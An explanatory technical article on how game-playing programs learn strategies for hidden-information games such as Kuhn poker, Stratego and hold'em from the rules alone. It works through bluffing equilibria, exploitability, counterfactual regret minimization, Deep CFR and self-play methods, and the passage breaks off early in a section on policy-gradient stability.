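# How AI systems learn winning strategies in games of hidden information from the rules alone

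## Hidden information and learning from the rules alone

In an imperfect-information game, some player lacks information that another player has. In poker, for example, players cannot see each other's cards. Stratego is a much larger game of this kind. Two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a board, see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are, and try to capture the enemy Flag. Nothing is hidden in chess or Go, so good play in poker or Stratego requires skills that a chess player never needs, such as bluffing, hiding strength, and choosing at random between actions in the right proportions. Programs now play several imperfect-information games better than the best humans, and some of them learned from only the rules and the results of their own games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos,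 a Stratego program that learned this way and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

The amount of hidden information varies enormously between games. In Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker, a player's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 combinations, while Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations in Stratego above 10^33. They also point to a difference in kind from chess, where the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position. With hidden information, the value of a decision depends on what the players did earlier and on what they would have done with other cards. For example, calling a bet in poker is a good idea if the opponent often bets with weak cards, but the visible cards and bets don't show how often that happens.

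### Kuhn poker and the basic terms

A three-card poker game shows all of this and is small enough to solve by hand. The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised it in 1950. The rules below come from his paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, but use the jack, queen and king that later writers substituted for his cards 1, 2 and 3.

Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw a card. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means declining to bet, or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins two chips from the other player. After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins one chip, or bet, and the first player must then fold or call. Nobody can raise. There are six possible deals and five ways for the betting to go, so there are thirty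 possible plays.

Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king, but the first player cannot tell which. These two positions form one information set, which consists of all the positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Here each player's policy is six numbers, one per information set. For example, one of the second player's numbers is the probability of betting a jack after a check.

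The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. If the king wins two chips, the other card has lost two. (Hidden information does not require this. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the players share one score and each sees everyone's cards except their own.)

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy does at least as well on average against any opponent as against one who also plays an equilibrium policy. The first player's average result when both play equilibrium policies is called the value of the game.

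Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one equilibrium policy, while the first player has a whole family of them. One number, α, picks out a member of the family, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/3. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tabulate the policies by card:

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, after a bet |
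|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call with probability α + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

The value is −1/18. The first player loses one chip every eighteen hands on average, and Kuhn attributed this to having to act first.

In the table, both players sometimes bet the jack, which cannot win a showdown, and the first player sometimes checks the king, which cannot lose one. Betting the jack is a bluff and checking the king is a trap, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) treats both as deceptive behavior. The deception follows from the payoffs, as the next calculation shows. The rules do not mention it, and neither player needs a theory of the other's psychology.

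### Why one jack in three

Suppose again that the first player holds a queen and checks, and the second player bets. Before the bet, the second player was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability b. So, on average, b of every 1 + b bets come from the jack and 1 comes from the king.

The first player loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so its average result is (2b − 2)/(1 + b). The two options are equally good when (2b − 2)/(1 + b) = −1. That gives 2b − 2 = −1 − b, so b = 1/3.

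If the second player bluffs with a jack less than one third of the time, calling with a queen is worse than folding. The first player then folds every queen, and the second player would do better to bluff with every jack. If the second player bluffs more often than one third, the first player calls with every queen, each bluff loses two chips where a check would have lost one, and the second player would do better to stop bluffing. One third is the only bluffing frequency at which neither player has a reason to change strategy. Similarly, the first player's calling frequency of α + 1/3 makes betting and checking equally good for a second player with a jack.

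The fraction depends on the stakes. For an ante of size A and a bet of size B, Kuhn gives the second player's bluffing probability as B/(2A + B), which is one third when the ante and bet are equal. The second player bluffs more often as the bet grows, until the bet reaches twice the ante. At that point bluffing disappears from the solution and the game's value is zero for both players. The second player stops bluffing because the first player checks every king and then calls with it, so a bluff of this size gains nothing even if the first player folds every queen.

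### What the bluff is worth

We can measure how much the second player's bluff earns by forbidding the second player to bet with a jack, keeping every other rule the same, and solving the game again. We add up the first player's winnings over the six equally likely deals and divide by six at the end. Let c be the probability that the second player calls a bet with a queen.

1. *First player holds the queen.* After a check, a bet can now only come from the king, so the first player folds to it. The queen wins one chip from the jack and loses one to the king, for a total of 0. Betting the queen would do worse, because the jack would fold and the king would call.
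2. *First player holds the king.* Checking wins one chip from each opposing card, for a total of 2. Betting wins one chip from the jack, which folds, and 1 + c on average from the queen, for a total of 2 + c. Betting is never worse, so the first player always bets the king.
3. *First player holds the jack.* Checking loses one chip to each opposing card, for a total of −2. Betting loses two chips to the king. Against the queen it wins one chip when the queen folds and loses two when the queen calls, which averages 1 − 3c. The total for betting is −1 − 3c.

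The first player's total is therefore c if they check with the jack and 1 − 2c if they bet with it. The first player will choose the larger total, and the second player wants that total to be as small as possible. That happens when the two totals are equal, at c = 1/3, where each is 1/3. Dividing by six gives +1/18.

This shows that the second player can hold the first player to 1/18. The first player can guarantee that much by betting one jack in three. The jack's total is then (1/3)(−1 − 3c) + (2/3)(−2) = −5/3 − c, and the king's is 2 + c. The sum is 1/3 over the six deals, whatever the second player does with queens, so the value is +1/18. Removing the two columns in which the second player bets a jack from Kuhn's own payoff matrix gives the same answer, 1/3 over six deals.

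The bluff thus moves the first player's result from +1/18 to −1/18, a difference of one ninth of a chip per hand. Listing the deals one by one shows where that difference comes from. The column for the ordinary game uses the equilibrium with α = 1/3, which Murgoci and colleagues take as their reference player.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result, bluff allowed | Bluff forbidden |
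|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | −1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| Total | | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Per hand | | −1/18 | +1/18 |

Only one row changes, the one in which the first player holds the queen and the second player holds the king. If the second player sometimes bluffs with the jack, the first player calls with the queen two times in three, and loses the bet as well as the ante when the second player has the king. If the second player never bluffs, the first player folds the queen and the king wins only the ante. The second player loses one chip on average with the jack whether or not they bluff, so the bluffs would look worthless to someone who judged them only by the hands in which they occurred. (Other values of α spread the loss differently over the deals, but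 the total is the same.)

Bluffing with every jack would be a bigger mistake than never bluffing. The first player would then call with every queen and could win at least 1/6 of a chip per hand.

### Measuring mistakes

Exploitability measures errors like these. It is how much an adversary who knows a fixed policy could win against it on average, beyond the game's value. The adversary knows the policy's exact probabilities but can't see the hidden cards. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability.

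*BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports that a Kuhn poker player who chooses between the two available actions by tossing a coin has an exploitability of 0.4583 chips per hand. This figure is the average over the two seats. The best possible opponent wins 1/2 a chip per hand when acting first against the coin-tosser and 5/12 when acting second, for a mean of 11/24. By the same measure, a player who is faultless except for never bluffing a jack in the second seat has an exploitability of 1/18, or about 0.056. That is roughly an eighth of the coin-tosser's exploitability, which is a lot given that only one of the twelve probabilities defining the player's strategy is wrong.

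Low exploitability protects a player from opponents who would take advantage of its weaknesses, but it does not ensure that the player wins as much as possible. Murgoci and colleagues ran the equilibrium policy, which does not look for weaknesses in its opponents, against a set of deliberately flawed players. Against one that folds far too readily, the best reply is to bet every hand and win a full chip each time, but the equilibrium policy won only 0.144 chips per hand. Against two of the other flawed players it won nothing on average, although a tailored reply would have won a quarter of a chip per hand.

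### What "from the rules alone" means

Nobody can solve Stratego by hand or fill in a table of its information sets, so the programs learn by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. A problem with this can be seen even in Kuhn poker. If each side keeps switching to whatever beats the other's current policy, the second player stops bluffing, the first player starts folding queens, the second player bluffs with everything, the first player calls with everything, and the cycle repeats. When Reddi and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on Kuhn poker in plain self-play, both ended up well ahead of random play but tended to oscillate in a similar way.

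A program learns from the rules alone when it trains with a simulator of the game and the final result, without human games, strategic advice or hand-made scoring of positions. The simulator has to set up or deal the game, list the legal moves, carry out the chosen one, show each player what that player is entitled to see, and report the result. For Kuhn poker this takes a few lines of code, none of which indicates that a king is worth betting. The simulator can be simple, but it must be fast, because learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of games. Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator for Stratego that executes millions of moves per second, and they limit their claims to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

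Two programs for Generals.io show what the definition excludes. In this online strategy game, two players spread armies over a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) began by imitating games played by expert humans. Its designers then added self-play, but self-play by itself led to an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. They corrected this with reward shaping, which adds human-designed rewards for intermediate achievements. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. This was sensible engineering, but it means the agent's play depended partly on people's existing views about good play.

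The later agent of Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used neither the human games nor the shaping. Its network started with random parameters and received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It counts as learning from the rules alone, with one qualification. A random player almost never finds the enemy general, so early training games placed the two generals close together and later ones moved them apart. This order of practice contains no advice about how to play, but it is not in the rules either, so a strict reader could object to it.

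### Three ways to build a player

Human.exe, the strongest Generals.io program that does no learning, plays a strategy its developers wrote using graph algorithms and dynamic programming. Stockfish, the chess program that won the 2016 computer championship, searched tens of millions of positions per second and scored the ones it reached with a human-designed formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula as a sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. AlphaZero, the program the paper introduces, also searches, but it learned how to score positions from its own games. Training by self-play does not guarantee strength, though. According to Straka and colleagues, Human.exe wins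 nearly every game against an earlier Generals.io agent that trained this way.

AlphaZero is the historical model for most of what follows, and it is a model with nothing hidden. At its center is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each move, and a number v that estimates the final result. In training, the program plays both sides. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position, using p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge where they lead. It then picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations chose it. Call those proportions π. At the end the rules supply a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

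(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities p toward the proportions from the search, which are usually better than the network's initial probabilities. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network then improves the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Silver and colleagues list everything AlphaZero received about the games. It had the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognize the end of a game and encode the board. Its input and output layers matched the grid of the board. It also had a maximum game length and the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration. It had no opening book or piece values.

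AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games on 5,000 of Google's specialized processors. It lost none of the 100 games in its first match against Stockfish, which was played at one minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report a fuller test in *AlphaZero*, with three hours per game plus fifteen seconds per move. This test is better evidence because a fixed minute per move is an unusual condition. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while searching about 60 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program from the same laboratory.

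The same method worked across games, but each game needed its own training. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The result still surprised people, because all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had relied on search with hand-built, game-specific knowledge.

Silver and colleagues suggested in 2018 that AlphaZero's algorithm could master "potentially any perfect information game". The limit to perfect information matters because AlphaZero's search starts from the position on the board, and a poker player does not know the position. In its matches, AlphaZero also played the move that its search had favored most. This is fine in chess, but in Kuhn poker, a second player who always does the same thing with a jack gives away at least a ninth of a chip per hand.

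## Regret minimization, from tables to neural networks

The cycling that spoils plain self-play in Kuhn poker also occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where it is simpler. Suppose a program plays against a copy of itself and always switches to whatever beats the copy's last move. If it starts with rock, it switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each of these policies is as bad as a policy can be, because an opponent who knows it wins every round. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that this is true of every policy without randomness in this game, and that some standard learning algorithms cannot produce any other kind. Over a long run, though, the program plays each move one third of the time, which matches the equilibrium policy of choosing each move with probability one third. The methods in this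 section let the current policy keep changing and use its average over time.

### Fictitious play and regret matching

In fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of just the latest one. Suppose the program again starts with rock against a copy of itself, and keeps its current move whenever two moves are equally good. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. It still cycles through the three moves, but each cycle takes longer and changes the average less. After 976 rounds it has played paper 36.0% of the time, rock 33.3% and scissors 30.7%. The best reply to that mixture wins an average of 0.027 points per round.

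In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average goes to zero, but this can take a long time, and every round requires a best response to the opponent's average policy. Computing one is easy in rock-paper-scissors, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that in a large game each best response is a learning problem of its own.

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, doesn't need best responses. After each round, the player works out what every action would have earned and compares it with what the policy actually earned on average. Summed over the rounds so far, the difference is the regret for that action:

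R^T(a) = Σₜ [uᵗ(a) − uᵗ(σᵗ)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here σᵗ is the policy in round t and u is the payoff. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

σ^(T+1)(a) = max(R^T(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R^T(b), 0)

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly.

For example, suppose a player starts with all three moves equally likely, which earns 0 on average, and the opponent plays paper. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so those are the regrets, and the player switches to scissors. The opponent now plays rock. Scissors loses a point, while rock would have earned 0 and paper +1, so this round adds 1 to the regret for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 0, 2 and 1, so in the third round the player chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

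Whatever the opponent does, a player who follows this rule has an average regret of at most Δ√|A| / √T after T rounds, where Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs and |A| is the number of actions. After enough rounds, playing any single action every time would not have given the player a noticeably higher average payoff.

This is useful because the average policies of two players with low regret form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε, and the first player won u per round on average. Then no fixed policy would have won the first player more than u + ε per round against the policies the second player used. A fixed policy gets the same average result against those policies in turn as it does against their average every round, so no policy wins the first player more than u + ε against the second player's average policy. By the same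 argument, the first player's average policy wins at least u − ε against any opponent. If both players adopt their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε by changing. The argument fails in games that are not zero-sum.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker players make several decisions per hand. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, handles them by running a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. One could also treat every complete plan for the game as a single action and apply regret matching to the plans, but the number of plans doubles with each additional information set that has two actions. Each Kuhn poker player has six such information sets and therefore 64 plans.

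The difficulty is that an action's payoff deep in the game depends on how often play gets there. CFR handles this with the counterfactual value. For player i, information set I and action a, it is

v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a)

The sum runs over the positions h in the information set. Here u(h, a) is the player's average final result if they take action a in position h and everyone follows the current policies afterwards. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h, assuming the player always chooses the actions that lead there. The value is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out the player's actual probabilities of choosing those actions.

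Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe one round of the algorithm as follows:

1. Go through the whole game tree and compute v(I, a) for every action at every information set, along with v(I), the value of the current policy there.
2. Add v(I, a) − v(I) to the running regret for that action.
3. At every information set, set the next policy by regret matching on the running regrets.

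Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. So keeping regret low at every information set also keeps it low for the whole game. The proof assumes that players never forget anything they have seen or done.

### One jack, four rounds

Kuhn poker is small enough to follow this by hand. Suppose both players start by choosing between their two actions with equal probability, and the first player holds the jack. If the first player bets, the opponent folds half the time and calls half the time. The first player wins one chip after a fold and loses two after a call, so betting is worth −0.5 chips on average. If the first player checks, the opponent checks half the time, and the first player loses one chip. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player folds or calls at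 random, losing 1.5 chips on average. Checking is therefore worth −1.25 chips.

The policy of doing each half the time is worth −0.875. Betting has a regret of +0.375 and checking has −0.375, so in the next round the first player bets every jack. (Strictly, CFR multiplies these numbers by 1/3, the probability of being dealt the jack. This doesn't affect the proportions.)

Bluffing with every jack is a good reply to an opponent who folds kings half the time, but the second player has been learning too. Against random play, calling with a queen or a king is better than folding, so from the second round they call every bet with either card. The bluff now loses two chips every time, while checking and then folding loses one.

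| Round | Probability of betting the jack | Value of betting | Value of checking | Running regret, betting | Running regret, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.25 | +1 |

By the fourth round the first player has overcorrected and stopped bluffing. If the first player bets some kings but no jacks, the second player loses an extra chip whenever they call with a queen, so the regret for folding queens rises. Once the second player calls with fewer than a third of their queens, bluffing with the jack does better than checking it, and the regret for betting it starts to rise again.

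In the second round, the first player now bets every card, so play never reaches the second player's decisions after a check. Those decisions get a weight of zero, and their regrets don't change. The regrets for the first player's decisions after checking and facing a bet still change, even though the first player never checks, because the weights leave out the player's own choices. This lets a player work out what would happen after an action they have temporarily given up.

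*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) notes that the current policy in plain CFR typically does not converge. The average policy is what approaches equilibrium. At a player's first decision, it is the ordinary average of the policies from all rounds. At later decisions, each round's policy is weighted by how likely the player's own choices under it were to lead there. Playing the average policy is equivalent to picking one past round at random before the hand starts and using that round's policy until the hand ends.

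Over the four rounds in the table, the first player bets the jack 47% of the time on average. In equilibrium the figure is at most one third, so four rounds are far too few. The general guarantee for CFR is

average regret ≤ Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where |I| is the number of the player's information sets. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4 chips, |I| is 6 and |A| is 2, so the bound promises an average regret below 0.01 chips only after 11.5 million rounds. That is very pessimistic. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, report that CFR converges much faster than its bound in practice.

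### Sampling and discounting

A full pass through the game tree of Kuhn poker covers thirty possible plays. Two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes, has more than 10^17 positions according to Brown and colleagues, so even one pass is a huge computation. Monte Carlo CFR, from 2009, visits only part of the tree in each round. In external sampling, the algorithm updates one player at a time, tries all of that player's actions, and draws one random action at each of the opponent's decisions and one random outcome for each deal of the cards. In outcome sampling, it follows a single play of the game from start to finish.

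To keep the estimates correct on average, the algorithm divides each sampled regret by the probability of having sampled it. With outcome sampling, this probability can be tiny. If a line of play comes up once in a thousand games, the algorithm multiplies its result by a thousand, so the estimates are very noisy. External sampling is less noisy, but it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier position and try a different move.

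Another way to save time is to change how the regrets add up. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative running regret to zero after each round. In plain CFR, a player doesn't retry an action that did badly early on until its running regret rises above zero. With CFR+, the regret for checking the jack would have started the second round in the table at 0 instead of −0.375 and ended it at +1. The first player would then have bluffed 27% of the time in the third round instead of 37.5%. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average policy. Weighting the four policies in the table by their round numbers lowers the average bluffing rate from 47% to 36%.

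The best proven bound for CFR+ is twice as bad as the one for CFR, but Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, describe CFR+ as at least ten times faster than CFR in many cases. They also show that CFR+ can be slow to recover from a very bad action. In their example, a player chooses between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the player picks each with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of about −333,333, so the first two actions each have a regret of about 333,333. After that, the gap between their regrets grows by only one point per round, so CFR+ needs 471,407 rounds before the player always picks the best action.

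Linear CFR, one of Brown and Sandholm's fixes, gives round t a weight of t. The first round soon hardly matters, and the player settles on the best action after 970 rounds. (The weights from 1 to 970 add up to about 471,000, so the total correction is about the same size.) Their more general method, discounted CFR, shrinks the old regrets a little every round. At round t it multiplies positive regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1), negative regrets by t^β/(t^β + 1), and the contributions to the average policy by (t/(t + 1))^γ. Setting β = 0 halves negative regrets every round. With α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2, which were chosen by experiment, discounted CFR did better than CFR+ in every game they tested. Combining linear weights with the floor at zero did worse than either change alone.

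Tables of regrets are still used when the game is small enough. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) treats discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ as the state of the art for solving poker endgames. Predictive CFR+ uses the last iteration's regrets to predict the next iteration's, and adds the prediction to the running total before choosing a policy. The paper's parallel implementation was tested on a final betting round with 93 positions in its betting tree, where it reached about one seventh of the exploitability of an existing open-source solver in the same time.

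### Cepheus and the size of the table

CFR+ produced the best-known result for this family of methods. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced in *Science* that they had solved heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the exploitability of their program, Cepheus, as below 1 milli-big-blind per game. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. So even the best possible opponent would win less than one big blind per thousand hands on average. For comparison, Steinberger describes 10 milli-big-blinds per game as a good margin between human players. Brown and Sandholm call the game "essentially" solved, since Cepheus's exploitability is not exactly zero.

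Cepheus learned its policy from the rules alone. Its exploitability figure is stronger evidence of what this kind of learning can produce than a match against professionals would be, because the figure applies to every possible opponent.

CFR does not extend to much larger games because it stores a regret for every action at every information set. Brown and colleagues count more than 10^14 information sets in limit hold'em. With up to three actions at each and four bytes per number, the regrets alone would take up roughly a thousand terabytes, and the average policy would need a second table of similar size. Merging hands that differ only in their suits makes the tables much smaller without changing the solution. But no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has 10^160 states according to Steinberger, which is too many for any table.

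### Abstraction

Before neural networks, researchers usually handled large games through abstraction. They solved a smaller version of the game that treated similar situations as identical, then used the solution in the real game. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game played with dice. Each player privately rolls one die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins at the end. By the second round, each player has one of 36 possible sequences of rolls. If players forget their first roll and remember only the sum, a 1 followed by a 5 becomes the same as a 4 followed by a 2, and the 36 sequences shrink to 11 sums.

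CFR's original proof doesn't cover this smaller game, because players in that game forget some information. Lanctot and colleagues extended the proof to games in which the merged situations have matching structures, payoffs and probabilities. These match exactly in the dice game, so a player who learns in the small game also has low regret in the full one. The researchers also proved a weaker bound for cases in which the payoffs match only approximately.

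Real poker hands rarely match so exactly, so designers describe each hand by features such as its chances of winning, and a clustering algorithm groups hands with similar features into buckets. Brown and colleagues, for example, used abstractions of flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that stops after the second betting round. The smallest reduces more than a billion information sets to 40,000 buckets. In no-limit games, designers also restrict bet sizes. When Brown and Sandholm tested their algorithms on no-limit endgames, they allowed an opening bet of half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips.

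A program built this way still computes its own betting strategy, but people decide which differences between situations matter. Brown and colleagues also describe a circular problem, because deciding which hands can safely share a bucket requires knowing how a good player would play them, which is what the program is meant to compute. Grouping hands badly can weaken the program's play, and according to Steinberger, earlier research found abstraction-based programs for no-limit hold'em to be highly exploitable. Libratus and DeepStack, which both beat professionals at that game, also relied on tabular CFR but added search during play.

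### Neural fictitious self-play

A neural network can replace the table. It takes a description of an information set and computes an output for each action, so it gives an answer even for situations that never came up in training. The network has to learn which situations are similar, whereas in an abstraction the designers decide this.

Johannes Heinrich and David Silver applied this idea to fictitious play in 2016. Each player in neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) has two networks:

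- *The best-response network* estimates how much each action will win against the opponent's current behavior. It trains by reinforcement learning on stored moves and results from the player's games.
- *The average-policy network* estimates how often the player has chosen each action in the past. It trains by imitation on a stored sample of the player's own best-response moves.

During training, each player uses a mixture of its average-policy network and its best-response network, so that its opponent faces something close to the average policy while the best-response network still produces new moves for the average-policy network to imitate. After training, the player uses only the average-policy network.

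NFSP only approximates fictitious play, because it uses what the first network has learned so far as the best response and what the second network can reproduce as the average strategy. But it needs no game tree or card buckets. Steinberger calls it the first sound application of deep reinforcement learning to large games of this type that learns only from individual plays. It learned a competitive limit hold'em strategy in 14 days on a single graphics processor, although the strategy's exploitability was not a record low.

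### Deep CFR

Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same idea to regrets. One network per player, the value network, predicts the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action does than the player's policy at that information set. Regret matching turns these predictions into the current policy. In each round, the algorithm makes a fixed number of partial passes through the game with external sampling, computes the advantages along the way, and stores them in a memory that holds up to 40 million entries. It then trains a new value network from scratch on samples from all rounds so far, minimizing

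t · Σₐ (r̃ᵗ(a) − V(I, a))²

averaged over the memory. Here r̃ᵗ(a) is the advantage sampled in round t and V(I, a) is the network's prediction. The factor t gives later rounds more weight, as in linear CFR. The prediction that minimizes this error is the weighted average of the sampled advantages. At any one information set this average is proportional to the running regret, and regret matching only needs the proportions.

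The network learns advantages instead of counterfactual regrets because counterfactual regrets are multiplied by the probability of reaching the situation. That probability is tiny after many decisions, so counterfactual regrets can differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes them hard for a network to learn.

A second network, the policy network, learns the average policy. While the algorithm makes a pass for one player, it stores the other player's action probabilities at every information set it visits in a separate memory, and the policy network trains on these records at the end of the run. Both memories keep a random sample of everything they have received. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent data instead, exploitability began to rise as soon as the memory was full, because the averages no longer included the early rounds.

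Each network had 98,948 parameters, about one for every ten thousand information sets in flop hold'em. The designers built in the ranks and suits of cards and the fact that the order of cards dealt together doesn't matter, but they gave the network no measure of how strong a hand is.

In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 milli-big-blinds per game, compared with 47 for NFSP with the same network design. Deep CFR did about as well as an abstraction with 3.6 million buckets. (Brown and colleagues add up both seats, so these numbers are twice what they would be if averaged, as for Kuhn poker above.) They could not measure exploitability in the same way in full limit hold'em, so they had the programs play each other and solutions of three abstractions. The table gives each program's average winnings in milli-big-blinds per game, with a margin of error of 2.

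| Program | Against NFSP | Against Deep CFR | Against 3.3 million buckets | Against 33 million buckets | Against 330 million buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | – | −43 | −40 | −49 | −55 |
| Deep CFR | +43 | – | +6 | −6 | −11 |

Deep CFR clearly beat NFSP but lost to the two larger abstractions. The largest is about the size of those used by Polaris, a program that beat human professionals by about 52 milli-big-blinds per game in 2007. Deep CFR, the first network-based version of CFR to work in large games, therefore came close to the results of years of work on abstraction, without the poker knowledge that went into that work.

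Steinberger then showed that Deep CFR works better without its policy network. His version, Single Deep CFR, saves the value network from every round. At the start of each hand it draws one at random, with later rounds more likely, and plays that round's policy for the whole hand. As described above, this amounts to playing the average policy, and it avoids the errors of training a second network to imitate that average. The saved networks are small, at under 400 kilobytes each. In a larger version of flop hold'em, Single Deep CFR beat Deep CFR when both used the same value networks. Their action probabilities differed by an average of 0.012 at the first decision of a hand and 0.175 by the sixth, evidently because the policy network had learned the common situations well but not the rarer ones.

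### How these methods compare now

Deep CFR can't directly use the faster update rules of CFR+ or discounted CFR. Its value network learns an average over samples from all rounds, but when an algorithm resets negative regrets to zero, the total depends on the order in which the regrets arrived. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building each round's totals from the previous network's predictions. It discounts those predictions, removes the negative ones, and adds the new round's advantages. Another network estimates the value of each position, which reduces the noise from sampling one play at a time.

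They compared two versions of this method with older methods in eight small and medium-sized games. The CFR-based networks generally converged faster than NFSP, and the new versions were the fastest in most games. They then trained four of the methods on flop hold'em and tested each in 20,000 matches against five programs with hand-written rules. The new versions won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average. Deep CFR lost 7.8. DREAM, a 2020 method that also uses value estimates to reduce noise, lost 2.0, with a margin of error of 3.1.

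Deep CFR lost to hand-written rules, which is surprising given its earlier results. Xu and colleagues used a version with outcome sampling because they wanted methods that learn from single plays without going back to earlier positions, and this made its data much noisier than the original's. Winnings against five fixed opponents also don't measure how exploitable a policy is.

Reddi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark measures exploitability in two small games. In Kuhn poker, Deep CFR came close to equilibrium within 100 rounds. It struggled in Leduc poker, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. Reddi and colleagues suggest that small prediction errors may matter more in such a short game. Steinberger gave a similar explanation for his own Leduc results, that with only three ranks, a slight deviation from the right probabilities reveals a lot about a player's card. Adding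 NFSP to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms made them less exploitable than plain self-play in both games, but they also fell short of equilibrium in Leduc. Tabular CFR can solve a game of this size, so the networks' difficulties there come from approximation, not from regret minimization itself.

NFSP and Deep CFR were attempts to fix self-play by building a game-theoretic algorithm around the networks. Such an algorithm may have been unnecessary. In 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, NFSP and ESCHER, a newer CFR-based method, did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods, which simply make actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected.

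## Keeping policy-gradient self-play stable

Policy-gradient methods need no table of regrets and no record of past policies. After each batch of games against itself, the program moves its network's parameters θ in the direction

E[Â · ∇ log π(a | o; θ)]

Here o is what the player has seen, π(a | o; θ) is the probability of the chosen action a, and Â is the estimated advantage of that action. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. Suppose a program plays rock, paper and scissors each one third of the time, chooses paper, and wins a point. With a learning rate of 0.3, one update raises the probability of paper to 40% and lowers rock and scissors to 30% each.

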